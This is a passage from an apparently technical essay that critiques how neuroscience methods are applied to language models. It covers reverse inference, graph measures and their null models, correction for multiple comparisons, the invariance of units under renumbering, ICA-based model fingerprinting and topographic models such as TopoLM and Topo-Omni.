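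Suppose a group of units is active in 80% of tasks that need theory of mind and in 40% of those that don't. If one task in five needs it, then 16% of all tasks need theory of mind and activate the units, while 32% activate them without needing it. So when the units are active, the probability that the task needs theory of mind is only one in three. Their activity is strong evidence that a task needs theory of mind only if they are rarely active in other tasks, and a localizer with one control condition can't establish that.

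Researchers have to estimate the 40% from published experiments when they study a brain, but in a model they can measure it by running thousands of varied inputs through the network. Tsvilodub and colleagues took a small step towards this with their test of entity tracking, which did reveal a rival explanation. NeuroCogMap's account of why models give false answers also relies on reverse inference, because it treats activity in a parcel labelled for fact-checking as a sign that the model is checking facts.

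Han and colleagues assigned their tasks to domains according to what is generally known about each brain network, and they say that many of the tasks have not been tested directly against brain responses. A cluster of neurons for their social tasks is therefore evidence that those tasks share neurons in the model, but calling the cluster a counterpart of the human theory-of-mind network requires a further argument.

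### Does specialisation need an energy budget?

Han and colleagues use their results to address an old question: whether the brain's specialised networks evolved partly to save energy. Neural activity takes up roughly 20% of the body's energy, and using a separate group of neurons for each kind of task keeps most neurons quiet at any moment. A language model's training objective contains no penalty for active neurons, so if models become specialised anyway, saving energy can't be necessary for specialisation.

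They propose interference as the alternative. A model often has to process several things at once, such as the grammar of a detective story, the suspects' motives and the path of a bullet. If the same neurons represented all of these, the signals could get mixed up. Learning would also suffer, since an update that improved arithmetic might damage what the model had learned about people. Separate neurons would reduce both problems.

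The argument that an energy budget is not necessary is sound. Han and colleagues also cite earlier cases without one, such as image networks that developed separate parts for faces and objects when they learned to recognise both. But this does not show that energy was unimportant in the evolution of the brain, because two pressures can lead to the same result and the brain may have been subject to both.

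The energy theory is about how many neurons are active, whereas attribution patching finds neurons whose changes affect an answer. A network could have nearly all its neurons active on every task while only a few determine each answer. It would count as specialised in Han and colleagues' analysis, but a brain that worked this way would save no energy. Measuring how many neurons are active during each task would show whether the models also have the sparse activity that the theory is meant to explain.

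Training can also indirectly limit activity in models, because developers commonly use weight decay, which penalises large weights. Bats and whales evolved echolocation independently, but models learn from text written by people, so they are not independent of human brains. If people tend to write about physics and feelings in separate passages, training on that text could lead a model to use separate neurons for the two subjects.

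The interference explanation is plausible, but Han and colleagues' experiments don't test it. One could test it by training several networks of the same design on the same tasks, varying how often the tasks occur together and whether training penalises activity. If the networks became more specialised when tasks occurred together more often, but the penalty made little difference, interference would be the better explanation. If the penalty made them much more specialised, energy would remain a strong candidate explanation for specialisation in the brain.

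## Are hubs, modules and small-world graphs in models real findings?

Network neuroscientists usually represent the brain as a graph, a set of points joined by links, and describe its shape with a few numbers. Brain graphs tend to have hubs, modules and a "small-world" structure, and several teams have reported such properties in artificial networks. But correlation matrices tend to produce some of these properties whatever data they are computed from. Finding them in a model is therefore weak evidence of brain-like organisation unless an untrained or randomised network lacks them.

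### Turning correlations into a graph

A researcher builds a graph from a correlation matrix by making each unit a node and linking two nodes if their correlation is above a chosen threshold. Suppose six units form two groups, ABC and DEF. Units in the same group correlate at 0.8. Between the groups, C and D correlate at 0.6 and every other pair at 0.4. A threshold of 0.5 gives seven links, which form a triangle within each group and connect C to D.

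A node's degree is its number of links. C and D have degree 3, and the other nodes have degree 2. A hub is a node with an unusually high degree, so C and D are the hubs of this small graph.

A node's clustering coefficient is the fraction of pairs of its neighbours that are linked to each other. A has two neighbours, B and C, which are linked, so its coefficient is 1. C has three neighbours, which make three pairs, but only A and B are linked, so its coefficient is 1/3. The average over all six nodes is 0.78.

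The path length between two nodes is the smallest number of links needed to get from one to the other. It is 1 from A to B and 3 from A to E, through C and D. The average over all 15 pairs is 1.8.

Modularity measures how well a graph divides into communities. It compares the share of links inside the communities with the share we would expect if the links fell at random and each node kept its degree:

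$$Q=\sum_{c}\left[\frac{L_c}{m}-\left(\frac{d_c}{2m}\right)^2\right]$$

Here *m* is the number of links in the graph, $L_c$ is the number inside community *c*, and $d_c$ is the sum of the degrees of its nodes. Each triangle has 3 of the 7 links and a total degree of 7, so *Q* = 2 × (3/7 − 1/4), or 0.36. Community-detection algorithms such as Louvain search for the division with the highest *Q*.

All of these numbers depend on the threshold:

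| Threshold | Links | Average clustering | Average path length | Modularity of ABC and DEF | Hubs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 6 | 1.00 | Undefined (two separate pieces) | 0.50 | None |
| 0.5 | 7 | 0.78 | 1.80 | 0.36 | C and D |
| 0.3 | 15 | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.10 | None |

The correlations are the same in every row, but hubs appear only in the middle one. *A Path Already Walked* (2026), which proposes applying these measures to transformers, warns that the threshold, the choice of inputs and the treatment of negative values can each change the results. It recommends fixing the share of links to keep before calculating anything else, and reporting how the results vary with the threshold.

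### Small-world compared with what?

A small-world graph is highly clustered but still has short paths. To decide what counts as high or short, researchers compare the graph's average clustering *C* and average path length *L* with those of random graphs:

$$\sigma=\frac{C/C_{\mathrm{rand}}}{L/L_{\mathrm{rand}}}$$

A value above 1 conventionally counts as small-world. Researchers often make the random graphs by rewiring, in which a computer repeatedly picks two links and swaps their ends. This keeps every node's degree the same. In the six-node graph, a single swap that replaces the links A–B and E–F with A–E and B–F reduces the clustering from 0.78 to zero, but the average path length only from 1.80 to 1.67.

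Exactly 54 graphs give the six nodes these degrees. Their clustering averages 0.21 and their path length 1.62, so the original graph's σ is about 3.3. But six of the 54, including the original, consist of two triangles joined by a link. A graph drawn at random from the 54 therefore has a one in nine chance of being as clustered as the original, so a high σ is not by itself statistically significant.

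Large graphs pose a different problem because σ grows with the number of nodes. Suppose each node has 20 links and the average clustering is 0.3. A random graph of 400 nodes would have a clustering of about 0.05, so $C/C_{\mathrm{rand}}$ would be 6. With 16,384 nodes, the ratio would be about 250. Comparing σ between a model with thousands of units and a brain map with a few hundred regions is therefore misleading unless the researcher matches the graphs' size and density.

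Small-world structure is also very common, so finding it in a model does not show that the model resembles a brain in particular. In 1998, Watts and Strogatz found it in the nervous system of a worm, the power grid of the western United States and a graph of film actors who had appeared together.

### Graphs of language models

Deng and Jin (2026), in *The Connectome of a Large Language Model*, make the most direct comparison between language models and the cortex. They ran a million tokens of educational web text through the 270-million-parameter and 1-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 3. They then built a graph for each layer, using 16,384 sparse features as nodes and connecting features that were active together. The features come from Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), a public collection of sparse autoencoders and transcoders for these models. A transcoder also produces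 sparse features, but it is trained to reproduce a feedforward block's output from the block's input.

Deng and Jin report that both models reproduce four properties of the cortex at similar values: small-world structure, modular communities, scale-free hubs, and a dissociation between structure and function. In a scale-free graph, the number of nodes with degree *k* falls roughly as a power of *k*, so most nodes have few links and a few have many. The hub features and the communities also had recognisable meanings. They conclude that learning to predict the next token pushes a model towards an organisation that parallels the cortex.

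The hubs may have simpler explanations. A feature that is active in nearly all kinds of text has many chances to occur alongside others, so its degree may mostly reflect how often it is active. A feature can also have a high degree because it belongs to a large community. If 100 features always occur together, each has at least 99 links, even though none is more important than the rest.

The choice of co-activation measure can also create a bias in the other direction. *The Geometry of Concepts* (2024) grouped the sparse features of Gemma 2 by how often they occurred in the same 256-token blocks. It tried several measures, including the phi coefficient, which is the Pearson correlation of two columns of zeros and ones. Suppose one feature is active in 1% of blocks, another in 10%, and the first never occurs without the second. Their phi coefficient is only 0.30, so a threshold of 0.5 would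 leave out the link.

Deng, Angstadt and colleagues (2026) used co-activation for a more modest purpose in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*. They linked features in adjacent layers of Gemma 2 whose activations correlated across the tokens of a prompt, after removing features that were active too often to be informative. With only a handful of prompts, some strong correlations will arise by chance. But the team also switched off the resulting groups of features, which represented concepts such as a country or the relation "capital city of", and this changed the model's answers. This is decent evidence that the groups matter, regardless of the shape of the graph.

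*The Dragon Hatchling* (2025) describes a new language-model design and analyses a graph of its weights rather than its activations. With a threshold of 1.2, the graph had 8,192 neurons and 46,820 directed links, or about one in every 1,400 possible links. A few neurons had far more links than most, and the graph became modular during training. The architecture stayed the same throughout, which suggests that training produced the modularity.

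### Communities of weight matrices

In *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025) found less resemblance to the human brain. Their "modules" are whole weight matrices, seven in each layer of three Llama-based models with about 7 billion parameters. They pruned the models separately for 174 sets of multiple-choice questions and recorded how much of each matrix remained. They also had GPT-3.5 label the questions with the skills they required, from a list of 53 cognitive skills. They combined the two sets of results into a skill profile for each matrix, and gave strong links to matrices with strong, similar profiles.

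The Louvain algorithm found communities of matrices with different mixtures of skills. But when the team grouped the skills by the matrices they relied on, the groups didn't match the four standard categories of memory, executive function, language and social cognition. The adjusted Rand index, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for a perfect match, stayed between about −0.05 and 0.08.

Bhandari and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on questions that matched a community's skills. The weights changed more when they trained only the matrices in that community than when they trained a random set of the same size, but accuracy did not differ significantly. Training all the matrices worked best. The team concludes that skills are less localised in these models than in the human brain, and compares the models to the brains of birds and small mammals, where specialised parts depend heavily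 on each other.

The fine-tuning result is useful because it has a suitable control. The mismatch with the four categories is harder to interpret because the list of skills includes echoic memory (a brief memory for sounds) and auditory processing speed, which a written question can't require. If many of the labels are unreliable, the groups wouldn't match the categories even in a model with highly localised skills.

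The evidence that communities are well connected has a similar problem. Bhandari and colleagues use the participation coefficient

$$P_i=1-\sum_{s}\left(\frac{k_{is}}{k_i}\right)^2$$

where $k_i$ is the degree of node *i* and $k_{is}$ is its number of links to community *s*. The coefficient is 0 if all the links go to one community. Most matrices scored between 0.6 and 1.0, which the team takes as a sign of integration across communities. But a node whose links spread evenly over four communities scores 0.75, and over ten communities 0.9. High scores are therefore what we would expect from a graph with hardly any community structure. The comparison with birds is also only a broad analogy, since the team did not calculate these measures for a bird's brain.

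### Predicting generalisation

Persistent homology is a way to study a graph without choosing a single threshold. It starts with no links, lowers the required correlation, and records when pieces of the graph join and when loops appear or fill in. In the six-unit example, the two triangles form when the threshold drops below 0.8, and they join when it drops below 0.6. A plot of the thresholds at which each piece or loop appears (its "birth") and disappears (its "death") summarises the results.

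Songdechakraiwut and Wu use a simplified version that leaves loops unfilled and needs only the sorted correlations, which makes it fast enough for much larger graphs. In the example, five of the 15 correlations join separate pieces (four of 0.8 and one of 0.6), and the other ten close loops.

Ballester, Arnal Clemente and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting the generalization gap in neural networks using topological data analysis*, used persistent homology to try to predict the generalisation gap, which is a network's accuracy on its training data minus its accuracy on new data. They tried to do this without any new data, using 96 image classifiers trained on CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs, and 54 trained on SVHN, a set of house-number images.

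For each network, they recorded the activations on the training images and defined the distance between two neurons as

$$d(i,j)=1-|r_{ij}|$$

so that strongly correlated neurons are close together. Persistent homology is too slow for all the neurons in a large network, so they repeatedly analysed samples, favouring neurons with high activations. Then they fitted linear models that predict the gap from various summaries of the births and deaths. Simple averages and standard deviations worked best, and the predictions were competitive with those of the winning methods in a competition on this problem.

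Predicting the gap is a sounder use of activation graphs than comparing them with the brain, because the predictions can be checked against the networks' true gaps. It is less clear why the method works. The summaries also separated the networks by depth, so some of their predictive power may come from the number of layers, which can be counted without recording activations. Predicting the gap from depth alone would help show how much the graph adds.

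### Correlation graphs are clustered by construction

If two units both correlate strongly with a third, they can't be unrelated to each other. For three units *x*, *y* and *z*, the correlations satisfy

$$r_{xy}=r_{xz}\,r_{yz}+p\,\sqrt{(1-r_{xz}^2)(1-r_{yz}^2)}$$

where *p* is the partial correlation of *x* and *y*, meaning the correlation that remains after removing what *z* can linearly predict. It can't be lower than −1, so

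$$r_{xy}\;\ge\;r_{xz}\,r_{yz}-\sqrt{(1-r_{xz}^2)(1-r_{yz}^2)}$$

If *x* and *y* both correlate with *z* at 0.9, the correlation between *x* and *y* must be at least 0.62. If both correlate with *z* at 0.8, the minimum is 0.28, and the correlation is 0.64 if *x* and *y* have no further relation (*p* = 0). At 0.5, the correlation can be negative, but it is still 0.25 if *p* = 0. Links in a correlation graph therefore tend to form triangles, which is what the clustering coefficient measures.

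Zalesky, Fornito and Bullmore's brain imaging paper *On the use of correlation as a measure of network connectivity* (2012) showed that correlation graphs are inherently more clustered than random graphs and therefore more likely to count as small-world. Graphs of partial correlations have the opposite bias.

An untrained network can have the same property. Suppose a layer has thousands of linear units with random weights, and its inputs vary in only two independent, equally strong directions. Each unit's weights on those two directions can be drawn as an arrow in a plane, and the correlation between two units is the cosine of the angle between their arrows. If we link units that correlate above 0.95, their arrows must be less than about 18 degrees apart, which is true of 10% of pairs. But two neighbours of the same unit have a 75% chance of being linked to each other, because both their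 arrows lie close to that unit's arrow. Paths average about 5.5 links, compared with 1.9 in a random graph of the same density, so σ is about 2.6 and the graph counts as small-world.

Real text varies in many more directions, which weakens the effect. But a few directions often account for much of the variation in a model's activations, and recording more tokens doesn't change that.

### Choosing a null model

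A null model is a comparison system in which the claimed structure should be absent. Different null models rule out different explanations:

| Null model | What stays the same | What a clear difference would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Rewired graph | The degree of every node | The degrees alone don't explain the structure |
| Random correlation matrix | The average and spread of the correlations, and the limits on triples | The use of correlations doesn't explain it |
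| Untrained network | The architecture and the inputs | Training produced it |
| Matched graph from another system | The size, density and strength of the links | It is more specific than a property that many systems share |

Rewiring is the most common way to build a random graph for comparison, but it ignores how the correlations among three nodes constrain one another. It can remove the link between nodes A and B even if both correlate with node C at 0.9, producing a graph that no correlation matrix could give. Zalesky and colleagues therefore recommend comparing correlation graphs with random matrices that obey the same constraint.

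Even for graphs of physical wiring, a poor null model can produce a spurious result. In *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks* (2026), artificial networks wired like a real nervous system seemed to have an advantage over random networks with similar overall statistics, but the advantage disappeared when the comparison networks also had the same node degrees. This held for five rewired graphs, each trained from three starting points.

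*Is Newborn Wiring Special?* (2026) tests the wiring of newborn brains in recurrent networks whose internal weights stay fixed. Shuffling the weights can change how strongly such a network amplifies its signals, as well as which connections are strong. This exaggerated the apparent benefit of the brain's wiring at one setting and hid it at another. With a better null model, the newborn wiring showed an effect, but a matched small-world graph that didn't come from a brain reached the same value.

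### The dead salmon

In 2009, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an fMRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. A common type of analysis found voxels that seemed to respond to the task. They wanted to demonstrate the problem of multiple comparisons. If a scan contains 8,000 voxels and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing a test by accident, about eight will pass. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With proper corrections, the salmon's "active" voxels disappeared. The study was a warning about uncorrected statistics, not evidence that fMRI in general finds activity where there is none.

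*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the demonstration with a BERT model whose weights are random. The researchers fed it 300 sentences from film reviews and averaged the activations over each sentence. They tested whether the main directions of variation in each layer correlated with the sentiment of the review. Several did at the usual threshold of p < 0.05, but the researchers deliberately did not correct for multiple comparisons.

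A probe, which is a simple classifier trained on the activations, also predicted the sentiment better than guessing. Correcting for multiple comparisons doesn't necessarily remove this kind of result, because the activations do contain the information. Even a random network gives different words different activations, so a probe can learn that "awful" tends to appear in bad reviews.

The paper distinguishes four problems, and all of them can affect graph studies:

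- Estimation error means that the result varies with the sample or the settings. Louvain, for example, can return different communities on each run, which is why Bhandari and colleagues ran it 100 times.
- Misspecification means that even the best explanation of the chosen type fits badly, as when an algorithm forces overlapping groups into separate communities.
- Non-identifiability means that several incompatible explanations fit equally well. Two quite different divisions of a graph can have almost the same modularity.
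- A mismatch between measurement and claim occurs when, say, a researcher measures clustering among correlations and concludes that a model processes information like a cortex.

The paper describes non-identifiability as the deepest of these. In its simplest example, two units both copy the input, and the output is on if either unit is on. Switching off one unit doesn't change the output, so an ablation could suggest that either is unnecessary. For the same reason, a graph hub could be important even if the model performs well without it.

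### Testing against randomised networks

To find out whether a trained network is responsible for a result, the paper proposes running the whole analysis again on *B* randomised networks. If *T* is the statistic of interest, such as a probe's accuracy, the p-value is

$$\hat p=\frac{1+\#\{b:\,T_b\ge T_{\mathrm{trained}}\}}{B+1}$$

The symbol # stands for the number of randomised networks that score at least as high as the trained one. With 20 randomised networks, the p-value is 1/21 (just under 0.05) if none of them scores that high, and 2/21 (almost 0.10) if one does.

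The researchers tried this with 100 randomised networks in each of three experiments. For sentiment, every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than the randomised networks, although the later layers came closer. For parts of speech, only the middle layers did significantly better than the randomised networks. The other layers may still contain grammatical information, since much of it is already available from the words themselves.

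The third experiment shows why it matters which weights are random. Probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the representations of their names in Pythia-160M, a small language model. The researchers randomised the transformer blocks but kept the learned word vectors. Probes explained about 45% of the variance from the word vectors alone and about 38% after the random blocks. Probes on the final layers of the trained model explained significantly more, so the trained blocks had learned geographic information that the word vectors lacked.

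The same test would suit the graph studies. *The Dragon Hatchling* comes closest to it, reporting that modularity appeared during training. Bhandari and colleagues used random subsets for fine-tuning and corrected their category comparisons for chance, but they don't appear to have tested the participation coefficients against rewired graphs or untrained models. *The Geometry of Concepts* states the null hypothesis that features which occur together are spread evenly through the activation space, but this concerns where features are located rather than the shape of a graph. Deng and Jin's abstract mentions no untrained or randomised control.

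Correcting for multiple comparisons would do little to settle Deng and Jin's claim. Each layer has about 134 million pairs of features, but with a million tokens, even a correlation below 0.01 could remain significant after a Bonferroni correction if both features are active often enough. Comparing the model with an untrained Gemma 3 would be much more informative. The untrained model would need its own transcoders, which makes the test more work, though a researcher could start with ordinary MLP neurons. Features with recognisable meanings wouldn't be enough to distinguish the trained model. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites work by Heap and colleagues in which sparse autoencoders found apparently meaningful features even in random transformers.

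Even if the trained model had more small-world structure than the untrained ones, the text could be the source. In *The small world of human language* (2001), Ferrer i Cancho and Solé linked English words that occurred near each other and found a small-world graph with scale-free hubs. Many sparse features respond to particular words or topics, so their co-activation graph may just reproduce the structure of the text. An easy test would be to build a word graph from the same million tokens, with the same size and density as the feature graph, and compare the two.

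## What changes because units have no position in space?

A graph records only which units are linked, so its hubs and modules don't depend on where the units are. Many other methods in brain imaging rely on the location of each voxel. A unit in most artificial networks has no location, only a number that shows where the computer stores its value. A researcher can change that number without changing what the network does.

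### The renumbering test

Suppose we put the MLP neurons of one transformer layer in a different order. Each neuron keeps its incoming weights, its constant and its outgoing weights. If *P* is the matrix that reorders the neurons, **W**₁ becomes *P***W**₁, **b**₁ becomes *P***b**₁ and **W**₂ becomes **W**₂*P*ᵀ. The nonlinear function σ acts on each neuron separately, so we can reorder the neurons before or after applying it:

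$$\mathbf{W}_2P^\top\sigma(P\mathbf{W}_1\mathbf{x}+P\mathbf{b}_1)+\mathbf{b}_2=\mathbf{W}_2P^\top P\,\sigma(\mathbf{W}_1\mathbf{x}+\mathbf{b}_1)+\mathbf{b}_2=\mathbf{W}_2\,\sigma(\mathbf{W}_1\mathbf{x}+\mathbf{b}_1)+\mathbf{b}_2$$

If we reorder the neurons in a layer and move their weights and biases with them, the network still gives the same output for each input. For the MLP neurons in one layer of the smallest GPT-2, the number of possible orders has more than 9,000 digits. We can also reorder the coordinates of the residual stream, as long as every layer uses the new order.

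If a result changes when we renumber the units, it reflects the numbering rather than the network. Renumbering doesn't change the correlation between two units or a unit's t-value in a contrast between two conditions. It reorders the rows of the mixing matrix in ICA, but each unit keeps its weights.

Methods that use position fail the test. For example, six units, A to F, might be in a row, with A, B and C responding more to sentences than to non-words. Brain imaging researchers often smooth their data by averaging each voxel with its neighbours to reduce noise. The table shows each unit's difference in response before and after smoothing, first in the original order and then with the units renumbered.

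| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original order | A | B | C | D | E | F |
| Difference in response | 4 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| After smoothing | 4.5 | 4.0 | 2.7 | 1.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| New order | A | D | B | E | C | F |
| Difference in response | 4 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 | −1 |
| After smoothing | 2.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

After smoothing, a threshold of 2.5 selects A, B and C in the original row, but in the renumbered row it selects D and E, which hardly respond to sentences.

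Cluster-size statistics have the same problem. They count a group of adjacent active voxels as a finding if it is larger than expected by chance. Reordering the row splits its one cluster of three units into three clusters of one. Only 144 of the 720 possible orders keep A, B and C together. A parcel defined as "positions 1 to 3" would contain A, B and C in one network but A, D and B in the other, and an atlas that labels position 2 "language" would label B correctly but D incorrectly.

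### What space does in a brain

Nobody could renumber a brain like this, because moving a neuron while keeping its connections would require longer fibres. Suppose A, B and C are all connected to one another and neighbouring positions are 1 millimetre apart. The connections take 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 millimetres of fibre in the original row and 2 + 2 + 4 = 8 in the new one. Fibres take up space and use energy, and signals take time to travel along them, so the second arrangement is worse even if it computes the same thing.

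The need to limit wiring may explain some of the structure in brain graphs. According to *Species-specific wiring of cortical circuits for small-world networks*, neuroscientists think that small-world wiring keeps the total length of fibre low while still letting distant neurons communicate. An ordinary language model has no fibre, so a small-world graph of its units would need a different explanation.

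Neighbouring neurons in the cortex tend to respond alike. In the early visual cortex, for example, the line angle that a neuron responds to most strongly often changes smoothly from one neuron to the next. Connections generally become sparser and weaker with distance, and correlations generally weaken too. Some of the correlation between neighbouring voxels comes from the measurement, however, because blood flow and smoothing both mix their signals.

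This smoothness makes brain maps harder to test. Two smooth maps can match fairly well by chance, since both consist of a few large patches. Meschke and colleagues therefore rotated their whole map around the cortex instead of shuffling its points. In an ordinary language model, shuffling the units within a layer is enough.

People also share an anatomy, so software can stretch each person's brain image to fit a standard template. A coordinate then refers to roughly the same place in everyone, which lets researchers average scans from 1,000 people. Localizers reduce the need for exact alignment, but researchers often still look for the most responsive voxels within a region taken from an atlas.

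### Unit 500 in two models

Two models trained from different random starting weights have no shared coordinates for matching their units. Reordering the units in a layer, along with their connections, doesn't change what the model computes, so the starting weights largely decide which unit ends up with which role. Unit 500 might respond to French in one model and to brackets in another. That other model might also spread the information about French over many units instead of having a single unit for it. Averaging unit 500 over ten models would be like averaging ten points picked at random, one from each of ten brains.

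Researchers can still compare models by what their units do. Liu, Ning and colleagues (2026), the team behind the ICA studies of GPT-2, used ICA for this in *FNF* (Functional Network Fingerprint). They wanted to detect whether a developer had copied and disguised someone else's model.

They ran ten Wikipedia texts through each model, recorded the output of a transformer block, and extracted 64 networks. For each network, they averaged the activity of its most strongly weighted units at every token, giving one time course per text. They then correlated the time courses of every network in one model with those of every network in the other, using Spearman's rank correlation, and averaged each pair's correlation over the ten texts. The final score is the highest of these 64 × 64 = 4,096 averages.

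The calculation never matches unit numbers across models. It resembles inter-subject functional correlation, except that two models read the same text instead of two people hearing the same story.

| Models compared | Relationship | Score |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B and its chat version | Fine-tuned from the same weights | 0.95 |
| LLaMA2-7B-chat and Llemma-7B | Both come from LLaMA 2; Llemma had 700 billion more tokens of training | 0.83 |
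| LLaMA2-7B-chat and Vicuna-v1.5 | Both come from LLaMA 2; Vicuna had 370 million more tokens | 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Same family, different sizes | 0.54 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and LLaMA3-8B | Different developers | 0.38 |
| LLaMA2-7B-chat and Amber | Same design, trained from scratch on different data | 0.30 |
| LLaMA2-7B-chat and OpenLLaMA-7B | Same design, trained from scratch on different data | 0.21 |

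Liu and colleagues also tried the renumbering test, permuting the parameters of three models and comparing each model with its original. The scores were between 0.997 and 0.999. In theory they should be exactly 1, and the shortfall probably comes from FastICA's random starting guess.

Common ancestry explains the high scores well. A fine-tuned model starts as an exact copy, so its unit 500 starts with the same role as the original's, and further training usually changes that role only gradually. In people, a shared developmental plan puts corresponding regions in similar places. Liu and colleagues therefore compare families of models to species rather than to individual people. The comparison is useful but imperfect. No two people start as copies of one adult brain, so a model and its fine-tuned version are more like one person before and after taking a course.

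The scores don't separate related from unrelated models very cleanly. Qwen2.5-7B and the 1.5-billion-parameter model in its family scored 0.46, not far above the 0.38 for the unrelated Qwen and LLaMA 3. Oddly, Vicuna has the lowest score of the LLaMA 2 variants tested, even though it had by far the least extra training. Taking the highest of 4,096 values pushes every score up, though this alone probably wouldn't produce 0.38. Unrelated models can also have networks that follow the same feature of a text, such as punctuation.

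The Qwen result suggests that inherited weights are not the only source of similarity. Models of different sizes can't simply be copies of each other, so much of their agreement may come from similar training data and methods. Amber and OpenLLaMA differ from LLaMA 2 in both their starting weights and their data, so we can't tell from their low scores which difference matters more. Training one design on the same data from two sets of random starting weights would separate the two effects.

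### Where position does matter

Artificial networks do have a few real kinds of position, including depth. We can swap two neurons within layer 3, but moving one of them to layer 20 would change what it receives and which later layers can use its output. NeuroCogMap's mild penalty for grouping features from distant layers therefore makes sense. Depth is only one dimension, though, and doesn't determine which neurons within a layer are close together.

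In convolutional networks, a common design for processing images, each unit responds to a small patch of the image, and units that respond to neighbouring patches sit next to each other in a two-dimensional grid called a channel. A layer has many channels, which detect different patterns. Scrambling the positions within a channel would break the network but renumbering the channels would not, so it makes sense to smooth activations across neighbouring positions but not across consecutively numbered channels.

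Each attention head is a group of coordinates with a real boundary. The head compares two tokens by multiplying their matching coordinates and adding up the products, and the total determines how much information moves from one token to the other. We can renumber whole heads without changing these totals, but swapping a single coordinate between two heads would change the totals in both. A head is therefore a bit like an anatomical region, although it has no neighbours.

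### Giving the units positions

Some researchers add space deliberately. The most direct way is to charge a network for its wiring during training. In its simplest form, the quantity to minimise is

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{task}}+\lambda\sum_{i,j}|w_{ij}|\,D_{ij}$$

where $\mathcal L_{\text{task}}$ measures errors on the task, $w_{ij}$ is the weight between units *i* and *j*, and $D_{ij}$ is the distance between them. The number λ sets the price of wiring.

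In *Spatially embedded recurrent neural networks reveal widespread links* (2023), Achterberg, Akarca and colleagues trained recurrent networks, whose units feed back into one another over time. They gave the units positions in three-dimensional space and penalised long-range communication. The trained networks still did their task well and became sparse, modular and small-world. In *Paying the price for reach* (2025), raising λ shortened the connections and made the networks more modular, while important long-range links remained. The best range for λ was 0.05 to 0.10, though this depended on network size. *Brain-inspired wiring economics for artificial neural networks* applies a wiring cost to four kinds of recurrent network, each with 131 units at random positions on a circle.

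Language models need a cheaper method because they have so many units. Rathi, Mehrer and colleagues (2024), in *TopoLM*, trained a model about the size of the smallest GPT-2 and arranged the 784 outputs of each attention and feedforward block on a 28 × 28 grid. They didn't charge for wiring. Instead, they added a "spatial loss" that is low when nearby units have similar activity:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{task}}+\alpha\,\mathcal L_{\text{spatial}},\qquad \mathcal L_{\text{spatial}}=\tfrac12\big(1-\mathrm{corr}(r_{ij},d_{ij})\big)$$

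Here $r_{ij}$ is the Pearson correlation between the activations of two units, and $d_{ij}$ is their closeness, which falls as the distance between them grows. The outer correlation is taken over all pairs of units in a small neighbourhood. The loss is 0 if $r_{ij}$ rises linearly with $d_{ij}$ and 0.5 if the two are uncorrelated.

In the six-unit example, suppose A, B and C correlate equally with each other, as do D, E and F, and the two groups are uncorrelated. If closeness is defined as 1/(1 + distance), the spatial loss is 0.16 in the original order and 0.68 in the new one. Both networks compute the same function, but training with this loss would favour the original order.

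Rathi and colleagues gave every layer its own random arrangement of units. Otherwise, the model could lower the loss by passing one spatial pattern up through all its layers.

The TopoLM team then compared responses to nouns and verbs, and measured clustering with Moran's *I*, which is near 0 when units are scattered at random and near 1 when neighbours almost match. TopoLM scored 0.48, a version without the spatial loss 0.11, and the human brain 0.96. Because fMRI blurs brain data, the team also blurred the models' activations, which raised TopoLM's score to 0.81 and the score of the version without the spatial loss to 0.60.

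The ordinary model's units have arbitrary positions, so nearly all of the apparent clustering behind its 0.60 could come from smoothing. If we blur independent random numbers on a grid with the same filter, side-by-side neighbours correlate at about 0.71 and diagonal neighbours at about 0.50, for an average of 0.60. TopoLM's 0.81 is therefore best compared with 0.60 rather than with zero.

The spatial loss made TopoLM slightly worse on two of three measures. Its perplexity was about 11% higher than the ordinary version's, and it scored five points lower on a test of grammar, but it scored three points higher on a set of language-understanding tasks.

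### Topo-Omni

TopoLM has a separate map for each layer, but in *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model*, AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues (2026) put a whole model on one sheet. Their model, Topo-Omni, is based on Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, which processes video, sound and text. The vision and audio layers are side by side on the sheet, with the language layers above them.

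After each layer, the team inserted a trainable matrix that maps the residual stream onto the layer's part of the sheet. A second matrix, the (pseudo-)inverse of the first, maps the activity back. They used the same spatial loss as TopoLM, with α = 20, and computed it in 100 random neighbourhoods at each training step. They trained Topo-Omni on 4,364 videos to produce the original Qwen model's captions, which kept Topo-Omni's behaviour close to Qwen's. They used no brain data or category labels in training.

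The team then ran standard localizers. They measured selectivity with *d*′, the difference between average responses divided by their standard deviation.

| Localizer | Preferred stimuli | Compared with | *d*′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Sentences | Non-words | 1.39 |
| Multiple demand | Arithmetic problems | Questions about stories | 0.54 |
| Faces | Faces | Objects | 0.36 |
| Scenes | Scenes | Objects | 0.21 |
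| Bodies | Body parts | Objects | 0.21 |
| Written words | Words | Objects | 0.19 |
| Theory of mind | False beliefs | False photographs | 0.15 |
| Objects | Objects | Words | 0.14 |

Most of these values are small. If the responses follow bell curves of equal width, a *d*′ of 0.36 means that a randomly chosen face produces a stronger response than a randomly chosen comparison stimulus about 60% of the time. The figure is 84% for language and 54% for theory of mind, where chance would give 50%. The p-values are all below 0.001, but the tests treat each of several hundred units as a separate observation. The spatial loss trains neighbouring units to respond alike, so there are far fewer independent observations.

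Suppressing the top 10% of face-selective units left the model hardly able to identify faces, while its accuracy on bodies, scenes and objects stayed mostly intact. Activating 15% of the face units made it classify nearly every stimulus as a face. The corresponding effects for bodies, scenes and objects were much weaker.

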